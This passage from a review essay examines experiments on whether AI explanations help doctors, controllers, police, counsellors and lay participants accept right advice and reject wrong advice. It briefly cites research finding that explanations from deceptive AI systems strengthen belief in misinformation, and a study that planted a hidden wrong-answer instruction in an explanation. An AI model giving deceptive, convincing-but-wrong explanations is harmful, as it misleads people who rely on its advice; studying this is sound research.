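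Faulty reasoning did not put the radiologists off, which suggests that they weren't persuaded by checking the reasoning. They may have recognised that the diagnosis was right and ignored the errors, or a long argument may have persuaded them despite the errors. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because each category contains only a few cases and the cases differed between kinds of advice. The short answers also sometimes included a brief explanation, so the comparison was between more reasoning and less.

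The ranked lists had a much worse effect. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with lists still adopted it in 80.0 per cent of cases if the comments contained errors and in 63.3 per cent if they did not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems to cover every possibility, so doctors stop looking for others. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with lists, compared with four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of the additional cases may also have been harder for the radiologists. Still, the lists contained more words than the step-by-step reasoning, so a longer explanation does not necessarily let a doctor check more.

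### The results compared

The table covers the experiments that varied the reasons given to clinicians. The third column is a judgement about the kind of reason, because few of the researchers measured whether the clinicians checked the reasons.

| Who | Reason given | Could they check it? | Effect on acceptance | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 intensive-care doctors (Nagendran and colleagues) | List of important measurements | The readings, but not the dose | None found | Not scored |
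| 222 physicians (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*) | Marks on the X-ray | Largely | Up 5.7 points in non-specialists; 3.4 in radiologists, possibly chance | No wrong advice |
| 121 telehealth clinicians (Gomez and colleagues) | Bar chart or similar photographs | Partly | 63% and 76%, against 69% with accuracy figures only | No wrong advice |
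| 457 hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | Heat map | Partly | Not reported as such; accuracy gain of 4.4 points instead of 2.9 | Accuracy loss of 9.1 points instead of 11.3, possibly chance |
| 220 physicians (Prinster and colleagues) | Marks on the X-ray, against typical X-rays | Marks, largely | 92.8% correct with marks, 85.3% with typical X-rays | 23.6% correct with marks, 26.1% with typical X-rays |
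| 116 skin clinicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Named and outlined features | Largely | From 77.1% to 79.5% | Accepted 67.9% instead of 63.0%, possibly chance |
| 153 primary care doctors (Xu and colleagues) | Heat map, similar images or text | Partly | No clear gain in accuracy over the bare prediction | Little change in accuracy, which was already very low |
| 125 readers of brain scans (Gaube and colleagues) | Marks on the scan | Largely, if there was a bleed | Rejected less right advice | No benefit reported |
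| 101 radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Step-by-step reasoning, against a short answer | Partly | Higher only for right diagnoses with faulty explanations | Accepted about 30% either way |

Marks on an image have the best record of increasing doctors' acceptance of correct advice. They may work because a doctor can verify them, but they also show her where to look, which would help even if she never questioned the diagnosis. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to compare marks accompanying correct advice with equally clear marks accompanying wrong advice, in doctors who had already given a diagnosis. None of the experiments in the table found a clear drop in acceptance of wrong advice when doctors were given reasons.

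### Advice that doctors accept without reasons

Doctors often follow a machine that gives no reasons, which limits how much reasons can add. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors in South Korea to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images again with an AI's diagnosis beside each one, but no confidence figure, heat map or other explanation.

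The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79.2 per cent of them. Professors switched less often (65.8 per cent) than senior residents (84.0 per cent) or junior residents (79.7 per cent). Keeping their own diagnosis more often did not help the professors, who were more accurate than senior residents without the AI but less accurate with it.

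The doctors were also selective. From the published counts, they must have accepted at least 84 per cent of the right advice they had first disagreed with, and at most 33 per cent of the wrong advice. They could check the advice only against the image and their own knowledge. The 33 per cent figure is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only five images. In some cases the doctors may also have simply changed their minds over three months, since they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared.

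Doctors also seem to take a machine's advice as seriously as a colleague's. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them. An earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, found that physicians were similarly indifferent to the source when the advice was bad, and that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss it. If doctors have no special distrust of machine advice, showing them the reasons for it can't win them over by reducing that distrust.

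Doctors can also match an AI's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an experiment published in September 2026, an AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions, and the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them, or 57 per cent. In consultations where the AI's suggestions were hidden, doctors still matched its wrong diagnoses 40 per cent of the time. Many of the errors that look like over-reliance are mistakes a doctor would have made alone, and the same is probably true of the skin clinicians who agreed with 63 per cent of the wrong diagnoses before they saw any reasons.

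Doctors can also fail to correct a machine when they can see evidence that it is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which appeared in July 2026, describes two experiments with 223 physicians. An AI classed invented patients as highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a drug, although the drug worked equally well in both groups. The physicians decided whom to treat and saw what happened to each patient, so they could have discovered that the classification was wrong. In the first experiment, most of them gave more doses to the patients the AI had classed as highly sensitive, and they judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their attitude to AI and their opinion of its reliability made no difference.

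Following the classification could have hidden the error, as an invented example shows. Suppose a physician treats 40 patients classed as highly sensitive to the drug and 20 classed as barely sensitive, and 60 per cent of each group recover. She sees 24 recoveries in the first group and 12 in the second. If she compares these counts instead of the recovery rates, the drug seems to work better in the patients the AI classed as highly sensitive.

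## Experiments that vary whether the expert already agrees

Most of the medical experiments varied the reasons but not whether the doctor already agreed with the advice. A researcher can separate the effects of reasons and prior agreement by giving experts some advice that matches their view and some that doesn't, and showing reasons with half of each.

The invented acceptance rates in this table show what such an experiment might find.

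| What drives acceptance | Advice matches the expert's view | Advice differs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior agreement alone | 90% without reasons, 90% with | 30% without reasons, 30% with |
| The presence of any reason | 90% without, 95% with | 30% without, 45% with |
| Checking the reasons | 90% without, 95% with sound reasons, 70% with unsound ones | 30% without, 50% with sound reasons, 20% with unsound ones |
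| Confirmation bias in reading the reasons | 90% without, 95% with | 30% without, 20% with |

On all four accounts, experts accept most of the advice that matches their view, even when it comes without reasons. The column for advice that differs from their view is more informative because the accounts' predictions clearly differ there.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers look for pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, called conflicts, and redirect one or both in time. Many conflicts have several safe solutions, and controllers develop their own ways of choosing among them. Researchers in this field use "conformance" to mean how closely a machine's solution matches the one the expert would have chosen.

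In an experiment published in 2014, Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested whether 16 controllers were more likely to accept recommendations that matched their own approach. The controllers first solved conflicts by hand. Later they saw the same conflicts, disguised, with recommendations they believed came from an automated system. Some recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and others showed a colleague's different but acceptable one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. The display was the same throughout, so the match raised acceptance without any added explanation.

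Even so, controllers rejected their own solutions in 25 per cent of cases. In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn considered three possible causes: controllers might not solve the same conflict the same way twice, they might distrust machines, or the display might not have made the solution clear enough. If controllers were inconsistent, some replays no longer matched what they wanted, and the original experiment probably understated the effect of agreement.

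The follow-up had 14 Swedish participants, five of them experienced controllers and nine trainees. Each solved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic so they would not recognise it. How consistent they were depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three participants turned the same aircraft to the right every time, but 11 were consistent in whether the aircraft they turned passed behind or in front of the other one. A recommendation can therefore match a controller's habit under one description and conflict with it under another, which makes "what the expert would have chosen" hard to define even in a simple task.

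The researchers tested for distrust of machines by telling the five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20, which left almost no refusals to compare. Two participants said they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with, so acceptance was a poor measure of agreement in this group. In a later questionnaire, the controllers rated the solutions labelled as human as more similar to their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Only four people provided complete data, so this is only weak evidence that the label affects how much experts feel they agree.

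The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. Both marked the headings that would lead to a conflict, but one covered only the aircraft's current speed and the other covered every speed at once. Trainees said the fuller version made the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand, but they accepted recommendations equally often with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 recommendations that matched their own approach and 12 of the 18 that didn't. Westin and colleagues treat this as a replication of the original result, but a difference of two decisions could easily be chance. They also suggest that the two displays may have been too similar to affect acceptance, since neither explained why the system preferred one solution to another.

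### Personal, group and optimised advice

In a larger experiment in 2022, Westin, Borst and colleagues varied both conformance and explanation (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32, who had roughly 20 years' experience on average. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, then returned several weeks later to supervise an AI agent that recommended solutions to two of those conflicts. The controllers could accept a recommendation or change it, for example by turning the aircraft a few degrees further. The Swedish controllers could also reject it.

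There were three kinds of recommendation. "Personal" advice was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, "group" advice was based on those of all the controllers together, and "optimised" advice was designed for safe separation with little detour, regardless of their preferences. Each kind came in three levels of detail. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds to avoid, and the highest added a written explanation that stated how far apart the aircraft would pass.

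More detail had no overall effect on acceptance or any other measure. Personal advice did not always do best either. In one Swedish conflict, controllers generally accepted personal advice as given and often adjusted the optimised advice, but in one Italian conflict, they generally accepted the optimised advice and adjusted the personal advice.

The Italian result may not be evidence against conformance, because the controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solutions than the "personal" advice. The researchers inferred each controller's habits from only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions, so the personal advice may have missed what they wanted. If so, they still preferred the advice that felt most like their own. However, a controller who liked a solution for another reason might also have rated it as more similar.

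Westin and colleagues then examined a preference they could measure directly, the distance a controller likes to leave between two aircraft. A wider gap gives more margin but usually takes an aircraft further off course. The researchers divided the controllers into two groups, those whose usual gap was near the one in the optimised advice and those whose gap was far from it. The table gives the results for one conflict, with the aircraft converging at 134 degrees, when controllers saw the most detailed explanation. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km).

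| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the optimised advice | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| "Near" group: usual gap differed by | Less than 1.0 | Less than 2.7 |
| "Far" group: usual gap differed by | More than 1.1 | More than 2.9 |
| Median change to the gap, near group | 0 | 1.05 |
| Median change to the gap, far group | 2.57 | 3.24 |

Suppose an Italian controller usually leaves about 10 nautical miles between aircraft. The system recommends a turn that would make two aircraft pass 7.7 miles apart when they would otherwise meet at the same point. If she sees only the line for the new heading, she has to estimate the gap and may leave the recommendation unchanged. If she reads in the text that the gap will be 7.7 miles, she can see that it is 2.3 miles less than she likes. If she then widens it by 2.57 miles, the median change in her group, the aircraft pass about 10.3 miles apart. A colleague who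 usually leaves 8 miles has little reason to change anything after reading the same text.

We would expect this if controllers use the explanation to check the advice. The same explanation reassures one controller and gives another a reason to intervene, so the two reactions can cancel out in the average, as may have happened in Nagendran and colleagues' study of intensive-care doctors. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people judge whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding does not necessarily increase acceptance.

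The evidence for this pattern is suggestive at best. The researchers divided the controllers into groups after noticing that their usual gaps fell into two clusters, and each group had only seven to nine members. In the Italian conflict in the table, the boundary between "near" and "far" was about one mile, so some controllers in different groups had almost the same preference. Of the 84 comparisons (seven measures at three levels of detail in four conflicts), 11 were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance alone.

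Ten of those 11 differences favoured the near group, which is fair evidence that controllers respond better to advice close to their own preference. There is less evidence that detail strengthens this effect. Six of the 11 differences appeared at the highest level of detail, but four appeared at the lowest, and in one of those four the far group agreed more with the advice. The far group tended to respond worse as detail increased, but not in the Swedish conflict in the table. The researchers also compared the two groups separately at each level, so they did not directly test whether more detail widened the difference between them.

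### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), also varied agreement and explanation, with 124 Dutch police officers. In an online survey, each officer read up to three vignettes about a burglary, a robbery at a cash machine and a stabbing, and the group completed 294 in total. In each vignette, the officer had to choose one of two places to go to cut off the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

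In earlier interviews, other officers had said which place they expected colleagues to choose. Robbers who attack cash machines usually escape by motorway in fast cars, for example, so a place beside the motorway matched professional judgement and the other place did not. The system recommended one of the two at random, with or without a reason. The reason for the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way, and the reason for the other place was that the suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town. Participating officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

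| Average trust | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice incongruent with professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice congruent with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice 0.38 points more when it matched their intuition (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). They trusted advice 0.13 points more when it came with a reason, but this difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40). Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation and that even well-explained advice will rarely overturn an officer's intuition.

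The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The top of the interval for explanations (0.40) is slightly above the best estimate for congruence (0.38), so the two effects could be equally large. Judging by the width of that interval, an effect of explanations had to be at least about 0.38 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The researchers say a larger sample might reveal a small effect, though they doubt it would matter in practice.

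The four averages are also more favourable to explanations than the overall result suggests. Reasons made no difference to trust in congruent advice but raised trust in incongruent advice by 0.25 points, so the gap between the two was half as large with reasons (0.27) as without them (0.53). If officers had read the reasons with confirmation bias, the gap should have grown. However, the interval for the change runs from a narrowing of 0.89 points to a widening of 0.37, so the experiment can't show whether reasons narrowed or widened the gap. It could reliably detect only a change of about 0.9 points or more, which is larger than the whole gap.

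The researchers also never asked the officers where they would have gone without advice. One group did choose without a recommendation, and its choices could have shown how many officers really preferred the "congruent" place, but the researchers left that group out because it could not test their hypotheses. Officers rated the congruent advice as closer to their own judgement by only about one point out of seven, so some probably disagreed with it and agreed with the other kind. The effect of an officer's own prior agreement may therefore be larger than 0.38 points.

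Trust was also only weakly related to what officers chose. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.3. On the published estimates, an officer with average trust follows the advice about 58 per cent of the time, and an extra 0.38 points of trust raises that to about 60 per cent. Agreement could also affect decisions without changing trust, so these figures may understate its full effect. But the results on trust alone don't show that officers act only on advice that confirms their view.

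### Stereotypes and the renewal of teachers' contracts

In the police experiment, agreement was based on professional knowledge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, examined agreement based on stereotypes instead. They predicted that decision-makers would follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, a tendency they call selective adherence.

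Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and chose which of three teachers would lose her job. A personnel officer had written a short assessment of each teacher, and either an algorithm or a team of consultants had scored her likely future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to follow the score or the assessment. For half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one.

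Most participants ignored the score, although the researchers had described it as 95 per cent accurate. Among 792 members of the public, 12.3 per cent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The difference is only just significant, and only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction. This gap was no larger for the algorithm's scores than for the consultants'.

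The difference was reversed among 1,203 civil servants, who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 5.0 per cent of cases when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The researchers surveyed them in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, relying partly on an algorithm that used nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also have wanted to appear fair in a survey run by a panel with links to the government.

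The experiment therefore gives no evidence of selective adherence among officials. The result for the public also has another possible explanation. The teacher with the Moroccan name always had the lowest score, so some participants may have been more willing to dismiss her whatever her score was. To show that the stereotype changed how people used the advice, the researchers would also have needed a Moroccan-Dutch teacher with a high score. They also didn't vary explanations, so the study can't show whether reasons reduce or strengthen such a bias.

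### Job counsellors and the reasons they already believed

An expert who agrees with a machine's conclusion may not agree with its reasons. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, studied agreement with reasons in a field experiment at a European public employment agency. A program rated newly unemployed people's risk of being out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. A counsellor could keep or replace the program's assessment, and then rated her confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. According to *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), which describes the same experiment, 79 counsellors in three job centres also saw the six features that had most influenced the program's assessment, while 77 in three other centres did not.

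The researchers could not ask the counsellors what they believed about unemployment, so they inferred it from the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments, including age, a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. They then counted how many of the seven appeared among the program's six reasons. The table shows average confidence, calculated from the published estimates.

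| | Reasons hidden | Reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| No match with counsellors' usual reasons | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more matches | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Seeing the program's reasons lowered counsellors' confidence by 0.25 points when none of the reasons matched their own, and raised it by only 0.03 when at least four did. Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that counsellors gain confidence from reasons they already believe. But most of the difference came from counsellors losing confidence in the uncommon cases where no reasons matched. When the researchers widened the comparison group to include cases with one or two matches, the difference between the two effects fell from 0.28 points to 0.03.

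A counsellor may be right to hesitate when a program's reasons include nothing she would have considered. The program may have found something she missed or made a mistake, and either possibility should make her less sure. Wan and colleagues call the relative gain in confidence unwarranted, but testing that would require comparing confidence with who later stayed unemployed, which they did not do.

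The design has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole job centres rather than individual counsellors to see the reasons, so they were comparing three centres with three others, but their tests treated the assessments as independent. They inferred counsellors' beliefs from assessments made after the counsellors had seen the program's verdict, which may have influenced those assessments. The confidence ratings also don't measure acceptance of the verdict, because a counsellor who had overruled the program was rating her confidence in her own assessment.

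### Sharing an adviser's reasons but not its conclusion

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, published in November 2026, more cleanly separates agreement with a conclusion from agreement with its reasons. The researchers first measured the personal values of 121 members of the public. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas, with answers from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser to ask about a similar decision. One adviser recommended what the participant's values favoured and appealed to those values. Another made the same recommendation but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite.

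One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the first adviser recommends the party because going shows that she cares. The second also recommends the party, but because it will enhance her reputation. The third tells her to stay at home because looking after a friendship also means not exhausting herself.

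Participants chose the third adviser in 40 per cent of cases, the first in 31 per cent and the second in 29 per cent. The first two gave the same recommendation for different reasons, and the difference between them was small enough to be chance (1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −3.7 to 7.2). So when a recommendation matched participants' presumed decision, whether the adviser also shared their reasons made no detectable difference to how often they chose it. The first and third advisers both shared participants' reasons, and participants preferred the third, which disagreed with their presumed decision, by 8.3 percentage points.

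A simple preference for confirmation can't explain that result. People may use advice to hear the other side, and prefer to hear it from someone who shares their values. When participants considered new tasks, such as letting an adviser send a message or screen job candidates for them, they no longer preferred the adviser that shared only their values, and chose it about as often as the one that also shared their conclusion. They wanted no adviser in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one, and in 38 per cent of choices about letting one act.

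The most useful test of whether reasons can persuade someone who disagrees would compare two advisers that recommend what the participant rejects, one for reasons she shares and one for reasons she doesn't. The experiment did not include the second adviser, although the researchers had written its answers for every dilemma. The participants also had no professional expertise to draw on, the dilemmas had no correct answers, and choosing whom to ask is not the same as following the advice.

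### Confirmation bias or evidence

Selten and colleagues attribute their result to confirmation bias, and Wan and colleagues do the same for theirs. But an expert's own view is also evidence, since it comes from training and experience. Suppose an expert is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases, a machine is right in 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. They are right about 90 per cent of the time when they agree, but the machine is right only 37 per cent of the time when they disagree. An unbiased expert should therefore accept advice that matches her view and refuse advice that doesn't, unless something in the reasons changes the odds, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

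This account explains the police officers' behaviour as well as confirmation bias does. An officer who knows that robbers usually take the motorway has a good reason to trust advice to go there. The vignettes were fictional and had no correct answer, so an officer who preferred the congruent advice was not necessarily mistaken. In the 2015 air traffic control follow-up, every recommendation would have resolved the conflict, and the best choice depended partly on what the controller could manage. Westin and colleagues argued at the time that the human can be the best judge where no agreed standard exists, but accepted that a system built to match people will sometimes reproduce their errors.

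Whether it is reasonable for experts to keep their own answer when a machine disagrees depends on how accurate the machine is. If the machine in the example were right 90 per cent of the time, it would be right in 69 per cent of disagreements, and an expert who still kept her own answer would be making a mistake. The controllers and police officers had no record of the system's past performance from which to judge its accuracy. The ear specialists in Yi and colleagues' study usually deferred to a machine that contradicted them without seeing any reasons, which is hard to explain if confirmation bias dominates.

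Agreement is also evidence only if the machine reached its answer independently. In the example, if the machine always copies the expert, their shared answer will be right 80 per cent of the time, not 90. In the first experiment, some controllers were shown replays of their own solutions, so the match was no evidence that they were right. They did not know the solutions were copied, so they may reasonably have treated the match as a second opinion.

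In 2015, Westin and colleagues suggested introducing new systems with advice that closely matches each controller's habits, then moving gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. That might well raise acceptance, but the controller would trust the machine because it had agreed with her, which doesn't show how good its own solutions are. When its advice began to differ from her habits, she would have had no practice in judging it.

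## Whether checking reasons helps people reject wrong advice

The most direct tests of checking have mostly involved non-experts, usually online volunteers who solved mazes, judged reviews or priced used cars for a few dollars. Their results matter because the advice was sometimes wrong and because some researchers varied how much work it took to check a reason, which studies of professionals have rarely done.

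### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

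The mazes came in three sizes: 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the route on a small maze | No difference |
| Drew the route on a medium maze | Possibly a fall, but within chance |
| Drew the route on a large maze | Fell |
| Gave the route in words ("left, up, right") | Higher than with a drawn route in medium and large mazes; no different from no route |
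| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall (large maze) | Fell to zero among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent (large maze) | Fell |

In the last experiment, participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the suggestion and earning less with the route as well. They gave up more credits to see these reasons where the reasons saved more work: about 17 more in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for one in words.

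Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. After the main experiment, the researchers recruited the people who read routes in words, so participants were not randomly assigned to the different kinds of route. The blue line is also a special case, because a machine that can detect where its own route breaks the rules could look for another route.

### The cost of checking in numbers

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could lose by accepting a wrong one.

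In an invented example, a correct answer is worth 100 points to a participant. Solving a small maze takes effort equal to 5 points, and solving a large one takes 60. Tracing a drawn route takes 4 points of effort in the small maze and 5 in the large one, while following a route described in words through the large maze takes 25. The route fails 20 per cent of the time, and she then has to solve the maze herself. The table shows her average gain.

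| | Accept at once | Solve it alone | Check the route first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, drawn route | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Large maze, drawn route | 80 | 40 | 83 |
| Large maze, route in words | 80 | 40 | 63 |
| Large maze, route in words, prize of 400 | 320 | 340 | 363 |

In the small maze, the person solving it catches the AI's mistakes with or without a route, so drawing one makes no difference. In the large maze, she would accept a suggestion that came without a route. A drawn route would be worth checking, but a route described in words would be worth checking only if the prize were bigger.

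If p is the chance that the machine is right, V the value of a correct answer, S the cost of solving and C the cost of checking, then checking beats accepting when

C < (1 − p)(V − S)

For the large maze and the smaller prize, the limit is 8 points. If the machine were right 95 per cent of the time, the limit would be 2 points, and she would stop tracing even the drawn route. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate machine, and are more likely to miss the mistakes it still makes.

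Checking must also be better than solving the problem alone, which requires C < pS. Expertise can make both easier. A senior auditor may see at once that a reason is unsound, but she may also reach her own conclusion in the time it takes to read the machine's reasons. The reasons help her only where checking is much quicker than doing the work, which the mazes guaranteed but few professional tasks do.

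The bonus result favours the explanation that participants weighed the effort of checking against the reward, because more money does not make a mistake easier to see. Even so, they may simply have noticed a line going through a wall.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested reasons that were harder to check. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw its reasons, given as highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

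On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words, 88 per cent. The average changed little because the reasons made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Reasons had the same two effects on the logic questions.

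For the book reviews, however, the reasons improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it. Each set of reviews contained only eight wrong recommendations, so the choice of reviews could account for much of the difference between the beer and book results.

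Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for both the AI's first and second choices whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. On the reviews, the AI was right in 18 of the 25 cases where it gave reasons for both choices, so people who rejected its advice in all of them would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

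These results differ from the maze results because a wrong route in a maze has to cross a wall, while a wrong argument for a logic question can sound just as good as a right one. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every wrong option, in the same style and at the same length as the arguments for the right ones. The flaw in a wrong argument can be found, but finding it may take as long as answering the question. The hospital clinicians who saw heat maps from deliberately biased models faced a similar difficulty, and the maps did little to help them reject the models' wrong advice.

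### Reasons with no content

People sometimes respond to a reason that contains no information. In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When she had five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she added that she had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93 per cent agreed. When she said instead that she was in a rush, 94 per cent agreed.

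When the favour involved 20 pages, the empty reason no longer raised agreement. With it, 24 per cent of people agreed, the same as with no reason, while giving a rush as the reason raised agreement to 42 per cent. People seem to have paid attention to the reason once the favour was large enough to matter, as the trade-off between effort and loss would predict.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a prototype that gave nutrition advice. People who received them reported about as much trust as those who received real explanations. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference. Reported trust is also a poor guide to what advice people accept.

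The maze results are some evidence that the mere presence of an explanation does not always persuade people. Routes described in words were long and tedious to follow, yet people who received them accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who received no route. Fluent prose may mislead people more than a list of directions does. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from deceptive AI systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

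### Used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested more recent written explanations on 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars, though none were professional dealers or appraisers. Participants used photographs and specifications to judge whether a car's asking price was reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

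Half the participants saw written explanations. Separately, half saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall conclusion.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts shown as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

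Written explanations clearly increased acceptance of right advice, but they did not measurably change how often people rejected wrong advice.

When the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing people this reduced their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be no more accurate in these cases, and both verdicts came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions. People had not been told whether a conflict between the verdicts was a sign of error, and showing them one made no difference to their decisions.

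Participants who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice, which is one hint that knowledge helps. They may also have rejected more of the right advice, in which case they were only more sceptical.

### Whether people read the reasons

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the participants who received it did not follow it.

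Some may have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong, but the timing suggests that many didn't read closely. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in this case, and across all the cases, participants spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them, as Gregor and Benbasat would have predicted. People are therefore least likely to read the reasons when they and the machine have made the same mistake.

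When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. These figures include people who saw no explanation. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who received a written explanation switched 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. They spent longer on the advice than people who saw no explanation, but the extra time barely helped them tell right advice from wrong advice.

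In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), the same researchers tested whether asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice reduces over-reliance. They found that it increased over-reliance on this task, compared with showing the advice immediately. The two papers probably share many participants, so they are not independent evidence.

### Evidence that people can open

People may do better if they can check the advice against its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can generate as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

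| Explanation shown | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation made no reliable difference, but people in every group followed right advice about twice as often as wrong advice. The car buyers were much worse at telling the two apart, accepting about 70 to 75 per cent of the right advice and 60 to 62 per cent of the wrong advice.

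The experiment can't show whether the documents caused this, because every participant could open them. Participants could also easily avoid a decision by choosing to do more research, whereas a doctor who rejects a recommended dose has to choose another.

The experiment is better evidence about when people check. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues describe, people had to follow links to outside websites to see the evidence, and they clicked on a source no more than 28 per cent of the time. Quicker access to the evidence probably explains part of this difference, as the maze experiments would suggest.

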